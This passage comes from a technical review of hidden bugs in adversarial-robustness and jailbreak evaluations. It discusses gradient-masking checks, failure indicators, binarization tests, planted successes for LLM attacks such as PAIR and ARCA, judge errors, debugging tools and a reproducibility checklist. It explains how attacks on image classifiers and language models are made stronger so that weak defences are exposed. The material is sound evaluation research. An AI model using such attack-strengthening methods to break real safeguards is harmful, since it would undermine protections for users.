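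Results on other tests change very little. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) measures attacks on agents that talk to a simulated user. Raising the simulated user's temperature from 0 to 1 changed ASR only from 28.4% to 27.0%, with 1,575 trials at each setting. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 test cases for agents. Its overall rate was also stable over three runs, although the counts changed in 14 of its 30 risk categories. Using large samples and reporting a total instead of comparing small groups both help keep results stable.

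### When an undisclosed setting is as harmful as a bug

Leaving out a detail does little damage if the result hardly depends on it. If *DUMA-Bench* had not reported the simulated user's temperature, readers would have been misled by about a point. An unreported setting is as harmful as a bug when it differs between two results and can change them by more than the gap between them. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack has a 96% success rate when scored by the keyword rule, and the persuasion attack has a 53% success rate when scored by Qwen3-30B. A reader who saw only those two percentages would conclude that translation is the stronger attack, but persuasion has the higher rate when Qwen3-30B scores both.

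That reader sees the same published number whether the authors chose the setting, inherited a default (as users of image-attack libraries often do), or asked for another value that the program ignored. Fixing a bug in the attack usually means running the experiment again, but if the result is correct, adding a sentence that names the judge and the number of attempts can make it usable. If the authors have also saved every answer, others can apply a different judge or count only the first five attempts.

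Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the available records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem with their own material. They state in their paper that all three judges worked from the same set of answers, but the thesis doesn't fully specify which answers each judge received.

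## Tests that reveal a broken attack

Researchers have devised tests to tell whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the attack was weak. In some tests, they look for results that a working attack could not produce. In others, they plant a weakness in the model and check whether the attack finds it.

### Simple checks on the results

The 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for evaluating defences. Several of its checks need only a few extra runs of the attack.

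One test is to remove the perturbation budget. With no limit, an attack could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so it should succeed on every image. If it doesn't, the search is broken, perhaps because the gradient is zero or the steps go in the wrong direction. A related test is to raise the budget gradually. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a success rate that falls as the budget grows points to a flaw in the attack.

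Another check is to double the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the shorter run stopped too early and the measured robust accuracy was too high. Attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues mention cases that needed a million. With the same random start and step size, the longer run begins by repeating the shorter one, so its success rate shouldn't be lower. If it is, the code is probably discarding successful adversarial examples found at earlier steps.

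PGD should also beat FGSM, its one-step version. When it doesn't, the step size may be too large, and a plot of the loss at each step will often show this.

Random noise should not beat an attack that follows the gradient. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If noise fools the model on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient is misleading, because of either gradient masking or a bug in the code that computes it. They also recommend comparing the gradient attack with attacks that use only the model's outputs. Both comparisons should be made image by image, since an average can hide images where only the weaker attack succeeded.

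Sabre's accuracy rose under attack, which breaks an even more basic rule. But an evaluation can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and note that Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest known at the time, does not meet every item.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking, which largely match the checks above. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside the network and, according to its inventors, showed none of the five signs.

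Popovic and colleagues tested a random-noise defense on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 63.4% with one version of it. They then averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to 48.0%, below the 50.9% without noise, so the apparent gain of 12.5 points came from masked gradients. PGD without EOT still beat FGSM by 9 points on the noisy network, so comparing those two attacks would not have raised suspicion.

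### Six indicators of failure

The checklist relies on researchers to run and interpret the checks. Pintor and colleagues automated part of this work by monitoring the attack. They define six failures, each with a suggested repair and an indicator that a program can compute.

| Failure | What triggers the indicator | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is unusable | It is zero, or computing it raises an error | Substitute a usable gradient with BPDA |
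| The gradient is noisy | The loss differs sharply between nearly identical images | Average over random changes with EOT |
| The attack code has an error | The final image fails although an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| The attack stops too early | The loss is still falling at the end | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | An image fools a simplified model but not the full one | Attack all the components |
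| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The second and fourth indicators need a threshold. To measure noise, the program computes the loss L₀ on the original image and the losses L₁ to Lₛ on s slightly altered copies:

V = min( (1/s) · Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

If the loss is 2.0 and the copies' losses differ from it by 0.8 on average, V is 40%. Pintor and colleagues used 100 copies and a threshold of 10%. In their main experiment, the two noisy defences scored 41% and 100% and all the other models scored about 3% or less, so a slightly higher or lower threshold would have flagged the same models.

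The fourth indicator measures how much of the attack's progress came in its last k steps. Pintor and colleagues describe attacks that lower a loss, and B(t) is the lowest loss found by step t of n:

D = ( B(n − k) − B(n) ) / ( B(0) − B(n) )

D is the share of the total fall in the best loss that came in the last k steps. If the best loss fell from 10 to 2 over the whole run, and 0.4 of that fall came in the last k steps, D is 0.4/8, or 5%. The indicator uses a k of 10 and treats a D of 1% or more as a warning. A ten-step attack that makes any progress always scores 100%, because its last ten steps are the whole run, so the indicator can't show whether such an attack had finished improving.

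Researchers are meant to check the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, since an unusable or noisy gradient would make the run pointless. They check the next three after the run. If the attack fails and none of the five has triggered, they rerun it with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### Returning the last image instead of the best one

The third indicator detects the PGD error mentioned at the start, in which a library returns the last image of a run even if only an earlier one fooled the classifier. Suppose PGD takes five steps from a picture of a cat. The margin is the classifier's score for "cat" minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means the attack has worked.

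| Step | Margin | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | Cat |
| 1 | 1.2 | Cat |
| 2 | 0.5 | Cat |
| 3 | −0.3 | Dog |
| 4 | −0.1 | Dog |
| 5 | 0.2 | Cat |

The attack succeeds at step 3, but the faulty code returns the image from step 5, so the evaluation counts the classifier as robust on this image. PGD can overshoot because it uses only the sign of the gradient and moves by the full step size even when a smaller step would be better. If the run had stopped after four steps, the same code would have recorded a success, so the extra step made the attack look weaker.

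The appendix to the earlier version of Pintor and colleagues' paper lists the affected releases as CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Earlier releases probably had the same fault. Pintor and colleagues recommend retesting every defence evaluated with the affected code, but don't estimate how many such defences there are.

AutoAttack has a related problem, which is that it returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This does no harm when researchers attack the model they are testing. In a transfer test, however, they run the attack on one model and try the resulting images on another. An altered image that failed on the first model might have fooled the second, but AutoAttack has discarded it.

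Returning the last image is a mistake when researchers use the library to measure robust accuracy, because an attack that succeeds at any step counts. A library developer could defend the choice for other uses, since PGD's update rule doesn't specify which image to return. The fix adds little computation. PGD already runs the classifier on each intermediate image to compute the next gradient, so the program only has to store the best result.

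The error can be large on a defence with noisy gradients. On k-winners-take-all, the defence described earlier that keeps only the k largest values in each layer, the original attack gave a robust accuracy of 67%, and the third indicator triggered on 23% of images. If the 23% is a share of all the images tested, returning the best image would by itself have lowered robust accuracy to 44%. Pintor and colleagues don't report that run because they made several repairs together.

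The same subtraction fails for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs. The indicator triggered on 33% of images, although only 32% counted as robust, possibly because a randomised defence can label the same image differently each time.

### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues recreated the original evaluations of seven defences, fixed the faults their indicators detected and reran the attacks on 100 images each.

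| Defence | Main repairs to the attack | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Use the network's raw scores, which give usable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Average over noisy copies; return the best image; add steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | The same three repairs | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Run 100 steps instead of 10 | 48% | 0% |
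| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Restore the sign function in PGD; run 100 steps instead of 50 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Use BPDA; aim for confident mistakes | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Add steps; avoid the label reserved for rejected images | 75% | 3% |

The paper's text gives the repaired JPEG result as 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images. The results table lists it as the fraction 0.01, which is 1%.

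In the evaluation of the fifth defence, a small change to PGD disabled the attack. The custom implementation omitted the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. Because the gradients were tiny, the attack barely changed the image.

These results show that the indicators can detect known faults, but not how often published evaluations are wrong. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because earlier work had shown their evaluations to be faulty. The exception was deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before. As controls, they tested an undefended model and an adversarially trained one, with robust accuracies of 0% and 48%, and no indicator triggered on either. Two controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

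The indicators are also designed to risk false alarms rather than miss faults. Pintor and colleagues applied two versions of APGD to six more published models, and on every model the attack failed on some images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They call these evaluations unreliable, but a single failure among ten images triggers that indicator, and they don't report a better attack that lowered any of the six results. The warnings could therefore come from weak attacks that overstate robustness, or from a search that gets stuck only when the limit is removed.

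More sophisticated attacks need these tests too. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left defensive distillation at 99% robust accuracy, and APGD with the difference of logits ratio loss left the defense from Turning a Weakness into a Strength at 68%. Switching to the other loss cut both figures to 3% or less.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators can detect only faults that someone has thought to monitor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct method, the binarization test. It changes the model so that an adversarial example must exist, then runs the original attack to see whether it finds one. SoundnessBench uses the same idea to test verifiers.

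For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Make many random copies of the image. Some are well inside the perturbation budget, and others use all of it.
2. Pass the copies through the defended network without its last layer, to get the internal features that this layer would normally receive.
3. Train a new last layer to label the inner copies 0 and the outer copies 1, with no mistakes.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the unaltered image, which has label 0.

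Every outer copy is a valid adversarial example because it is within the budget and has a different label from the original image. The attack's score is the share of images on which it finds any adversarial example. Everything before the last layer is unchanged, including anything that might have been blocking the attack.

The test could be so easy that a useless attack would pass. As a control, Zimmermann and colleagues try about as many random changes as the real attack makes queries to the model. A good attack should score at least 0.95 and clearly beat the random search.

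Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Nobody had previously broken two of those eleven. One of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used in its evaluation found the planted examples only 4% of the time. This low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the evaluation code. The network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using statistics from the data, were still updating those statistics during the attack, so the model kept changing. Once they froze the layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less. They don't report how much of the drop came from the bug and how much from the extra steps.

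The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, tries to detect and reject adversarial images, but its evaluators had used an attack that ignored the detector. To expose this, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test in two versions. The attack must find a planted image that the detector accepts in one version and one that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector cannot reliably do both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

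### What the binarization test misses

The original evaluations of two defences passed the binarization test even though they were faulty. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack itself worked, but the code called it with the wrong label, so it pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. This meant the attack could correct images that the classifier had already mislabelled. The test can't detect this bug because its new classifier labels every starting image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. The other faulty evaluation passed because the test was too easy. Random search alone succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and the researchers could not find settings that made the test harder.

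An attack can also fail the test and still break the defence. According to the paper's abstract, stronger attacks pass. However, the improved attack scored below 0.95 on four of the thirteen defences, even though it greatly reduced their robust accuracy. A low score means that the attack's failures are poor evidence of robustness, but its successes still count because anyone can check an adversarial example directly.

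All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the eleven-out-of-thirteen result measures how well the test detects flawed evaluations, not how common they are. The standard version of the test works only if the tester can retrain the defence's last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues advise researchers with unusual designs to build their own version.

Two years later, the test helped expose a new defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that views each image at several resolutions, adds random noise and combines predictions from several layers. The original attack passed only 60% of the planted tests. The researchers then built a stronger attack in stages, on 100 images from CIFAR-10:

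| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack a copy that combines predictions by simple averaging, then transfer the images | 32.6% |
| Also average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Also adjust the loss and add further steps | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their best attacks reduced robust accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%.

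The first version of this critique had the opposite kind of bug, which let the attack mentioned earlier change pixels by far more than the permitted 8 brightness levels. The code ran several attacks in a row, and each one measured its budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. A planted example might not expose such a bug, because an attack that exceeds its budget finds adversarial examples easily. The tester has to measure the size of the changes separately. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues save the finished images to disk, and a second, independent program checks them against the original images and the original defence.

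### Planted successes for language models

These tests don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because many jailbreak methods don't use gradients and a language model's answer is a long text rather than one of two labels. But a researcher can still plant a known success and check whether the code finds it.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) did this for ARCA and GBDA, two automated attacks older than GCG. Even when allowed to change 30 tokens, neither attack made the chat model Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase more than 8% of the time. Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak.

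To find out which, the researchers built test cases with known solutions for GPT-2, a small, much older model. They took a short phrase from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of it and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if the earlier text contains an open bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. They chose the rarest next token as the target. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, and the brute-force search had already found at least one.

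ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence of robustness. They weren't evidence of a bug either, since both attacks largely succeed at the easier tasks they were designed for, according to the paper. The planted targets were rare tokens rather than harmful answers, and the compute needed for the search limited the test to GPT-2.

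*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests attacks on complete defended systems, including filters that have no usable gradient. Its standard attack tries token replacements without using gradients. Choosing the replacements by gradient instead gave an average success rate of 42.7%, which the paper lists as a drop of 45.3%. In image tests, a gradient attack doing worse than a gradient-free one would suggest gradient masking. It is a weaker sign for language models, because replacing a whole token is a large change and the gradient is only a rough guide to its effect.

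### Known answers and models without refusals

A planted success can also test the scoring. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) makes models refuse questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaks them. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the researchers don't need a judge to decide whether it is useful. On the hardest problems, the PAIR attack cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 80% compared with the original model, and two other attacks cut it by more than 40%. A judge that looks only for refusals would count many of those wrong answers as successes.

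Models with their refusals removed offer another control. If a jailbreak test reports almost no harmful answers even from such a model, the cause must be something other than refusal, such as a broken template, a faulty judge or a lack of ability. *Willing but Unable* (2026) uses these models to separate refusal from inability in code generation. It tests models of three sizes, with and without their refusals, on 70 programming tasks three times each, for a total of 1,260 answers. It records separately whether the model refused, whether it wrote complete and valid code, and whether the code contained the security flaw the task was meant to elicit, because a refusal and a syntax error would look the same if only the flaw were recorded.

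Nguyen and colleagues ran the control with no attack by repeating unchanged requests. This control plays a similar role to random noise in image tests. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, lists cases in which the attack got a lower harmfulness score than the plain request. A lower score doesn't necessarily indicate a bug, because rewording can confuse a model. In another example, the attack hid a word in a picture made of text characters, and the model misread the word and gave harmless advice about supporting children.

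Language model tests can also lose successes that the attack has already found, much as PGD code does when it returns the last image. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge model declined to score 240 answers. One attack produced 197 of these, and 152 of the 197 were successful jailbreaks. Counting every unscored answer as a failure would have understated that attack's success rate by 7 to 9 points for each affected safeguard, making the weaker safeguards look better. The strongest safeguard's result would not have changed, because it blocked almost every request before the judging step and so had no unscored answers under this attack.

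## Tools and working practices that find silent bugs

The tests in the last section check whether the attack is weak. General debugging tools can catch some of the bugs in the rest of the evaluation code.

### Checking a model on one batch

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a free library of the same name that runs 18 checks on a PyTorch model using a single batch of data, usually in about a second. Some checks test whether the outputs are finite and differ between examples. Others run a training step and confirm that every trainable parameter changes and every frozen one stays fixed. Another checks the cross-entropy loss of an untrained classifier, which should be close to ln C for C classes, or about 2.3 for ten, because the classifier can only guess.

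torchtest2 tests whether the examples in a batch affect one another by replacing the first example with a copy of the second and running the model again. The outputs for the other examples should stay the same. This check found a bug in timm, a widely used collection of image classifiers. The code for one model, GCViT, mixed information between images, so a prediction depended on which other images were in the batch. In a robustness test, an altered image that barely fools this model in one batch could fail to fool it in another.

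torchtest2 also found three text models that ignored the attention mask, which marks the filler tokens a model should disregard. Their predictions changed with the amount of padding.

To measure detection, Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool. A tool got credit only if it flagged the faulty version of a model and passed the version without the planted bug.

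| Tool | Planted bugs detected | Healthy models failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Training monitor | 48% | 13% |
| Original torchtest checks | 40% | 24% |
| Training repeatedly on one batch | 22% | 0% |
| One training step without a crash | 0% | 0% |

Programmers often recommend training on one batch until the loss falls, but most of these bugs don't stop the loss from falling.

Over three random seeds, 14 healthy models failed at least once. Gwardys classed eight of these failures as correct findings, five as false alarms and one as a side effect of shrinking the model for the test. Milder warnings were more common, and 23% of healthy models got a warning or a failure. A warning that first appears after a code change is therefore more informative than one that was always there.

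The tool can detect a much smaller share of real bugs. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow and found nine that were silent. A tool that examines only the model could detect three of those nine, and three of the 18 silent training errors in a second collection, or six of 27 (22%) overall. Gwardys could recreate five of the six, and torchtest2 flagged all five.

The other 21 were in the training loop, the data handling, the framework or the scoring. In one, the program computed accuracy from arrays whose shapes didn't match, and the same kind of error could corrupt an ASR. torchtest2 would also miss evaluation code that leaves a model in training mode, because torchtest2 sets the mode itself before each check. The batch normalisation bug that the binarization test exposed was probably of this kind.

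### Reading code without running it

A linter is a program that flags likely mistakes in source code. Ordinary linters look for fixed patterns, so they can't check whether an experiment makes sense. For *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) had a large language model write 66 questions about common errors in scientific code, each with examples of faulty and correct programs. A small model on the researcher's own computer then answers every question about each file.

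One question is whether a program scales its data using averages that include the test set. Doing so is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches training and makes the results look better than they should.

The tool did much worse on real code than on the test files written for it, where it was 97.7% accurate. On hand-labelled notebooks from the competition site Kaggle, it found every case of this scaling error, but only 65% of its warnings were correct. It found 18% of the cases in which someone had reused a test set, and none in which the training and test data overlapped.

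Samsonau also ran the tool on code from published papers in fields such as chemistry and economics. In a set of papers held out until the questions were final, 40 of 74 warnings were correct, a precision of 54%. In an earlier set, used to refine the questions, precision was 62% overall but only 24% for the errors rated most serious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the warnings as correct or incorrect, and a model from the same family had generated the questions, so the two may make the same mistakes. Nobody searched the published code for bugs the tool had missed, so its recall there is unknown.

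In one case, the tool correctly warned that a speech synthesis program accepts a random seed but never uses it. Jailbreak code can have the same fault, and the tool might find it there. But none of its five categories covers attacks or judges, and it reads one file at a time, so it can't detect a mismatch between a file that sets the chat template and another that calls the model.

### Planted bugs for AI agents to repair

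AI agents can open many files, run the program and try out a fix. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this on programs with known bugs. They started with 22 working programs, each written for a different Kaggle competition, and had an agent plant bugs in the data handling, model, training or output code. They kept an altered program only if it crashed or its score fell by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation between runs (or by 10% if they hadn't measured that variation).

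They then applied each change separately to the clean program to see which ones did harm. A machine learning practitioner reviewed 30 of the bugs and judged 27 plausible in real code.

Fourteen AI models tried to repair the programs. A full repair meant recovering at least 99% of the clean score and fixing every planted bug, as judged by another language model.

| Bugs per program | Best full-repair rate of any model | Individual bugs fixed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
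|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 82.7% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 80.9% |
| 23–60 | 9.1% | 54.9% |

Much of the drop in full repairs occurs because a full repair requires fixing every bug in a program. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 80.9% chance of fixing each bug, it would fix all ten in 12% of programs. It actually did so in 14%.

When the programs had ten bugs, Opus 5.5 brought the score back to normal in 64% of them. In about half of all the programs, it did so with bugs still in the code, because it had improved other parts of the program enough to offset them. A researcher who stops debugging once the score looks right can also leave bugs in the code.

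Wu and colleagues distinguish visible bugs, which lower the validation score shown to an agent while it works, from silent bugs, which harm only the final test predictions. All ten models in their closer analysis fixed silent bugs less often than visible ones. In one case, an off-by-one error in the label numbering left the validation score at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. This can happen if the code that writes the final predictions numbers the classes from 1 instead of 0, which makes every prediction wrong even if the model works correctly. A similar error in a jailbreak program could pair each answer with the next request on the list, so the judge would score the answer for the wrong kind of harm.

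Another silent bug added random noise to the test predictions. An untrained 9-billion-parameter model treated the small gap between its validation score (0.804) and the clean program's (0.809) as the bug and spent 43 turns adjusting an unrelated setting. After training on thousands of repair tasks, the same model opened the file that writes the predictions and removed the noise.

These repair rates probably overstate how well the agents would do on a new research program. The agents knew the code had bugs, and their instructions included the score the clean program should get. Someone measuring a new attack has neither piece of information.

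### AI checks of published papers and code

Published work comes without a list of its errors, so people have to confirm what an AI checker reports. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 machine learning papers. They reviewed all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. When they planted 90 errors in their own papers, the checker found 60% of them.

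Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, though the reviewers thought 86 could affect a paper's results or mislead readers. The checker processed only the papers, not their code, so it might flag a robust accuracy of 0.01% as impossible with 100 test images, but it couldn't find a bug that produced a plausible number.

The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so readers can learn very little from a flag alone. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which three other models flagged most of the articles they were given, from eight journals, as containing "clear errors", and one flagged almost every article. The share of articles flagged varied much more by model than by journal.

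Comparing a paper with its code is closer to what robustness research needs. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches from complaints on GitHub and reproduction reports. In one, the paper lets a layer scale and shift its values by any amount, but the code restricts both the scale and the shift to between 0 and 1. The best two of the 22 language models tested each found 46.7% of the mismatches. One of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also helped confirm the mismatches when given a description of each, which suggests that it has more trouble finding an error than recognising one.

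Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test excludes ordinary bugs unrelated to the method a paper describes, so a model could get a perfect score and still miss attack code that returns the last image of a run instead of the best one.

Other checkers run the code. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had an agent audit 133 figures and tables from 36 papers before publication. The papers' authors had first filled in a checklist stating what their code could reproduce and under what conditions. The check failed for 85 results, but 68 of these failures gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. Private data or a very long running time can make a check fail even if the code is correct. Three of the 48 successful checks still turned up something that needed an explanation or a repair.

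Human reviewers approved 20 issues in ten papers and later closed all of them. Some authors changed their code, while others supplied missing material or explained what the code was meant to do, so not all 20 issues were confirmed bugs.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger project with less human checking, in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at the 2026 conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers checked the prize-winning entries themselves. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers also had to withdraw one accusation because the reproduction had compared running times in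 different units. The 23% of papers flagged for false or disputed claims therefore need a closer look, but the figure shouldn't be read as an error rate.

### What working practices can catch

Researchers can also prevent or expose silent bugs by changing how they work. The table gives examples from earlier sections of errors that each practice could be expected to find.

| Practice | Would catch | Would miss |
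|---|---|---|
| Compare with a trusted reference run | Batching code that changes a model's answers | A bug in a library that both runs use |
| Save the exact tokens sent to the model | A missing chat template, system message or whitespace token | A faulty judge |
| Read transcripts | Answers that only translate the request; gibberish scored as harmful | A weak attack whose failures look like ordinary refusals |
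| Stop on unknown settings | A misspelled option | A valid option that the program never applies |
| Pin software versions | A default that changes between two runs | Any bug in the pinned version |
| Release prompts and answers | Judge errors and wrong totals | A bug that weakened the search for prompts |
| Re-implement independently | Bugs in the original program | Errors in the paper's description of the method |

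Only comparison with a reference run has a measured detection rate. TrainCheck, which supplied the second collection of bugs that Gwardys used, learns rules from training programs known to work and checks new runs against them. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. These were training errors, so the rate may not apply to jailbreak tests. To get a reference for a new attack, a team could first run an old attack on a model with published results for every test case, then compare the results case by case.

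Saving tokens, as *AdversariaLLM* does, can expose bugs that sometimes have large effects. The missing whitespace token in the Llama 2 experiment changed ASR by 28 points, and anyone who compared the target's tokens with those of a real answer from the model could have seen it. Nobody seems to have counted how many bugs researchers catch this way.

Reading transcripts takes longer, but even a small sample can reveal common faults. If a fault affects 5% of the answers, 50 randomly chosen transcripts have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including it at least once. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is only 39%. The transcript should cover the grader as well as the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends saving what the grader received, its scoring instructions and its decision, so that a reader can tell a bad answer from a grading error. *Seven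 simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses log reading to check the quality of a run of 40 hacking challenges.

Even a tool for finding silent bugs can ignore a setting. An early version of torchtest2 let users list the parameters that should stay frozen, but silently skipped some valid names when two parts of a model shared the same parameter. It now handles these names and warns about any name that matches nothing. Such a warning wouldn't have helped with the speech synthesis program, where the seed was a valid option that had no effect. Users can catch this kind of bug by changing the setting and checking whether the output changes. For example, answers generated at a temperature of 0 should be very different from those generated at a very high temperature.

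Pinning software versions lets researchers rerun the original experiment and then change only the version to see whether an update altered the result. Pinning also preserves old bugs, and it has no measured benefit in these studies.

The evidence for releasing research materials comes mostly from cases where they were missing. *Beyond the Text* (2026) set out to audit 188 code repositories produced by AI research agents, but 79 lacked the data or trained model needed to check them. Releasing materials doesn't guarantee that results can be reproduced, though. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data, in which only 25% succeeded.

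For jailbreak papers, the saved model answers may be more useful than the code, since others can rescore them. A team with good reason to withhold harmful answers can still publish the verdict on each request.

Independent re-implementation takes the most work of these practices. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* reports that one researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162 (64%). As with Jailbreak Foundry, a failed attempt doesn't show which program is wrong, and even a successful one can repeat a misreading of the paper. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* invites careful reports of failed reproductions to an official conference track, which gives researchers some reason to finish explaining a discrepancy. A team with little time could have a colleague rewrite only the scoring code, which is usually short, and run it on the saved answers.

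### A checklist

The order below puts the cheapest checks first, so that a team finds most faults before it pays for the full experiment.

1. Make the program stop on any unknown setting, and record the value it actually used for every other setting, along with all software versions.
2. Change the seed, temperature and judge one at a time on a few requests, and confirm that each change has an effect.
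3. Print the exact tokens for a few requests, and compare them with the model developer's own chat template.
4. Run the scoring code on answers whose correct verdicts are known, including a refusal, a harmful answer and some gibberish.
5. Test the attack on a case where it must succeed, and reproduce one published result case by case.
6. Run the full experiment, and save every prompt, answer and verdict.
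7. Read at least 50 randomly chosen transcripts, including both successes and failures.
8. Ask an AI agent to compare the paper with the code, and confirm each reported error by hand before acting on it.
9. Have someone who hasn't seen the scoring code write a new version and recompute the result.
10. Publish the code, versions, prompts and verdicts, and the answers too if they are safe to release.
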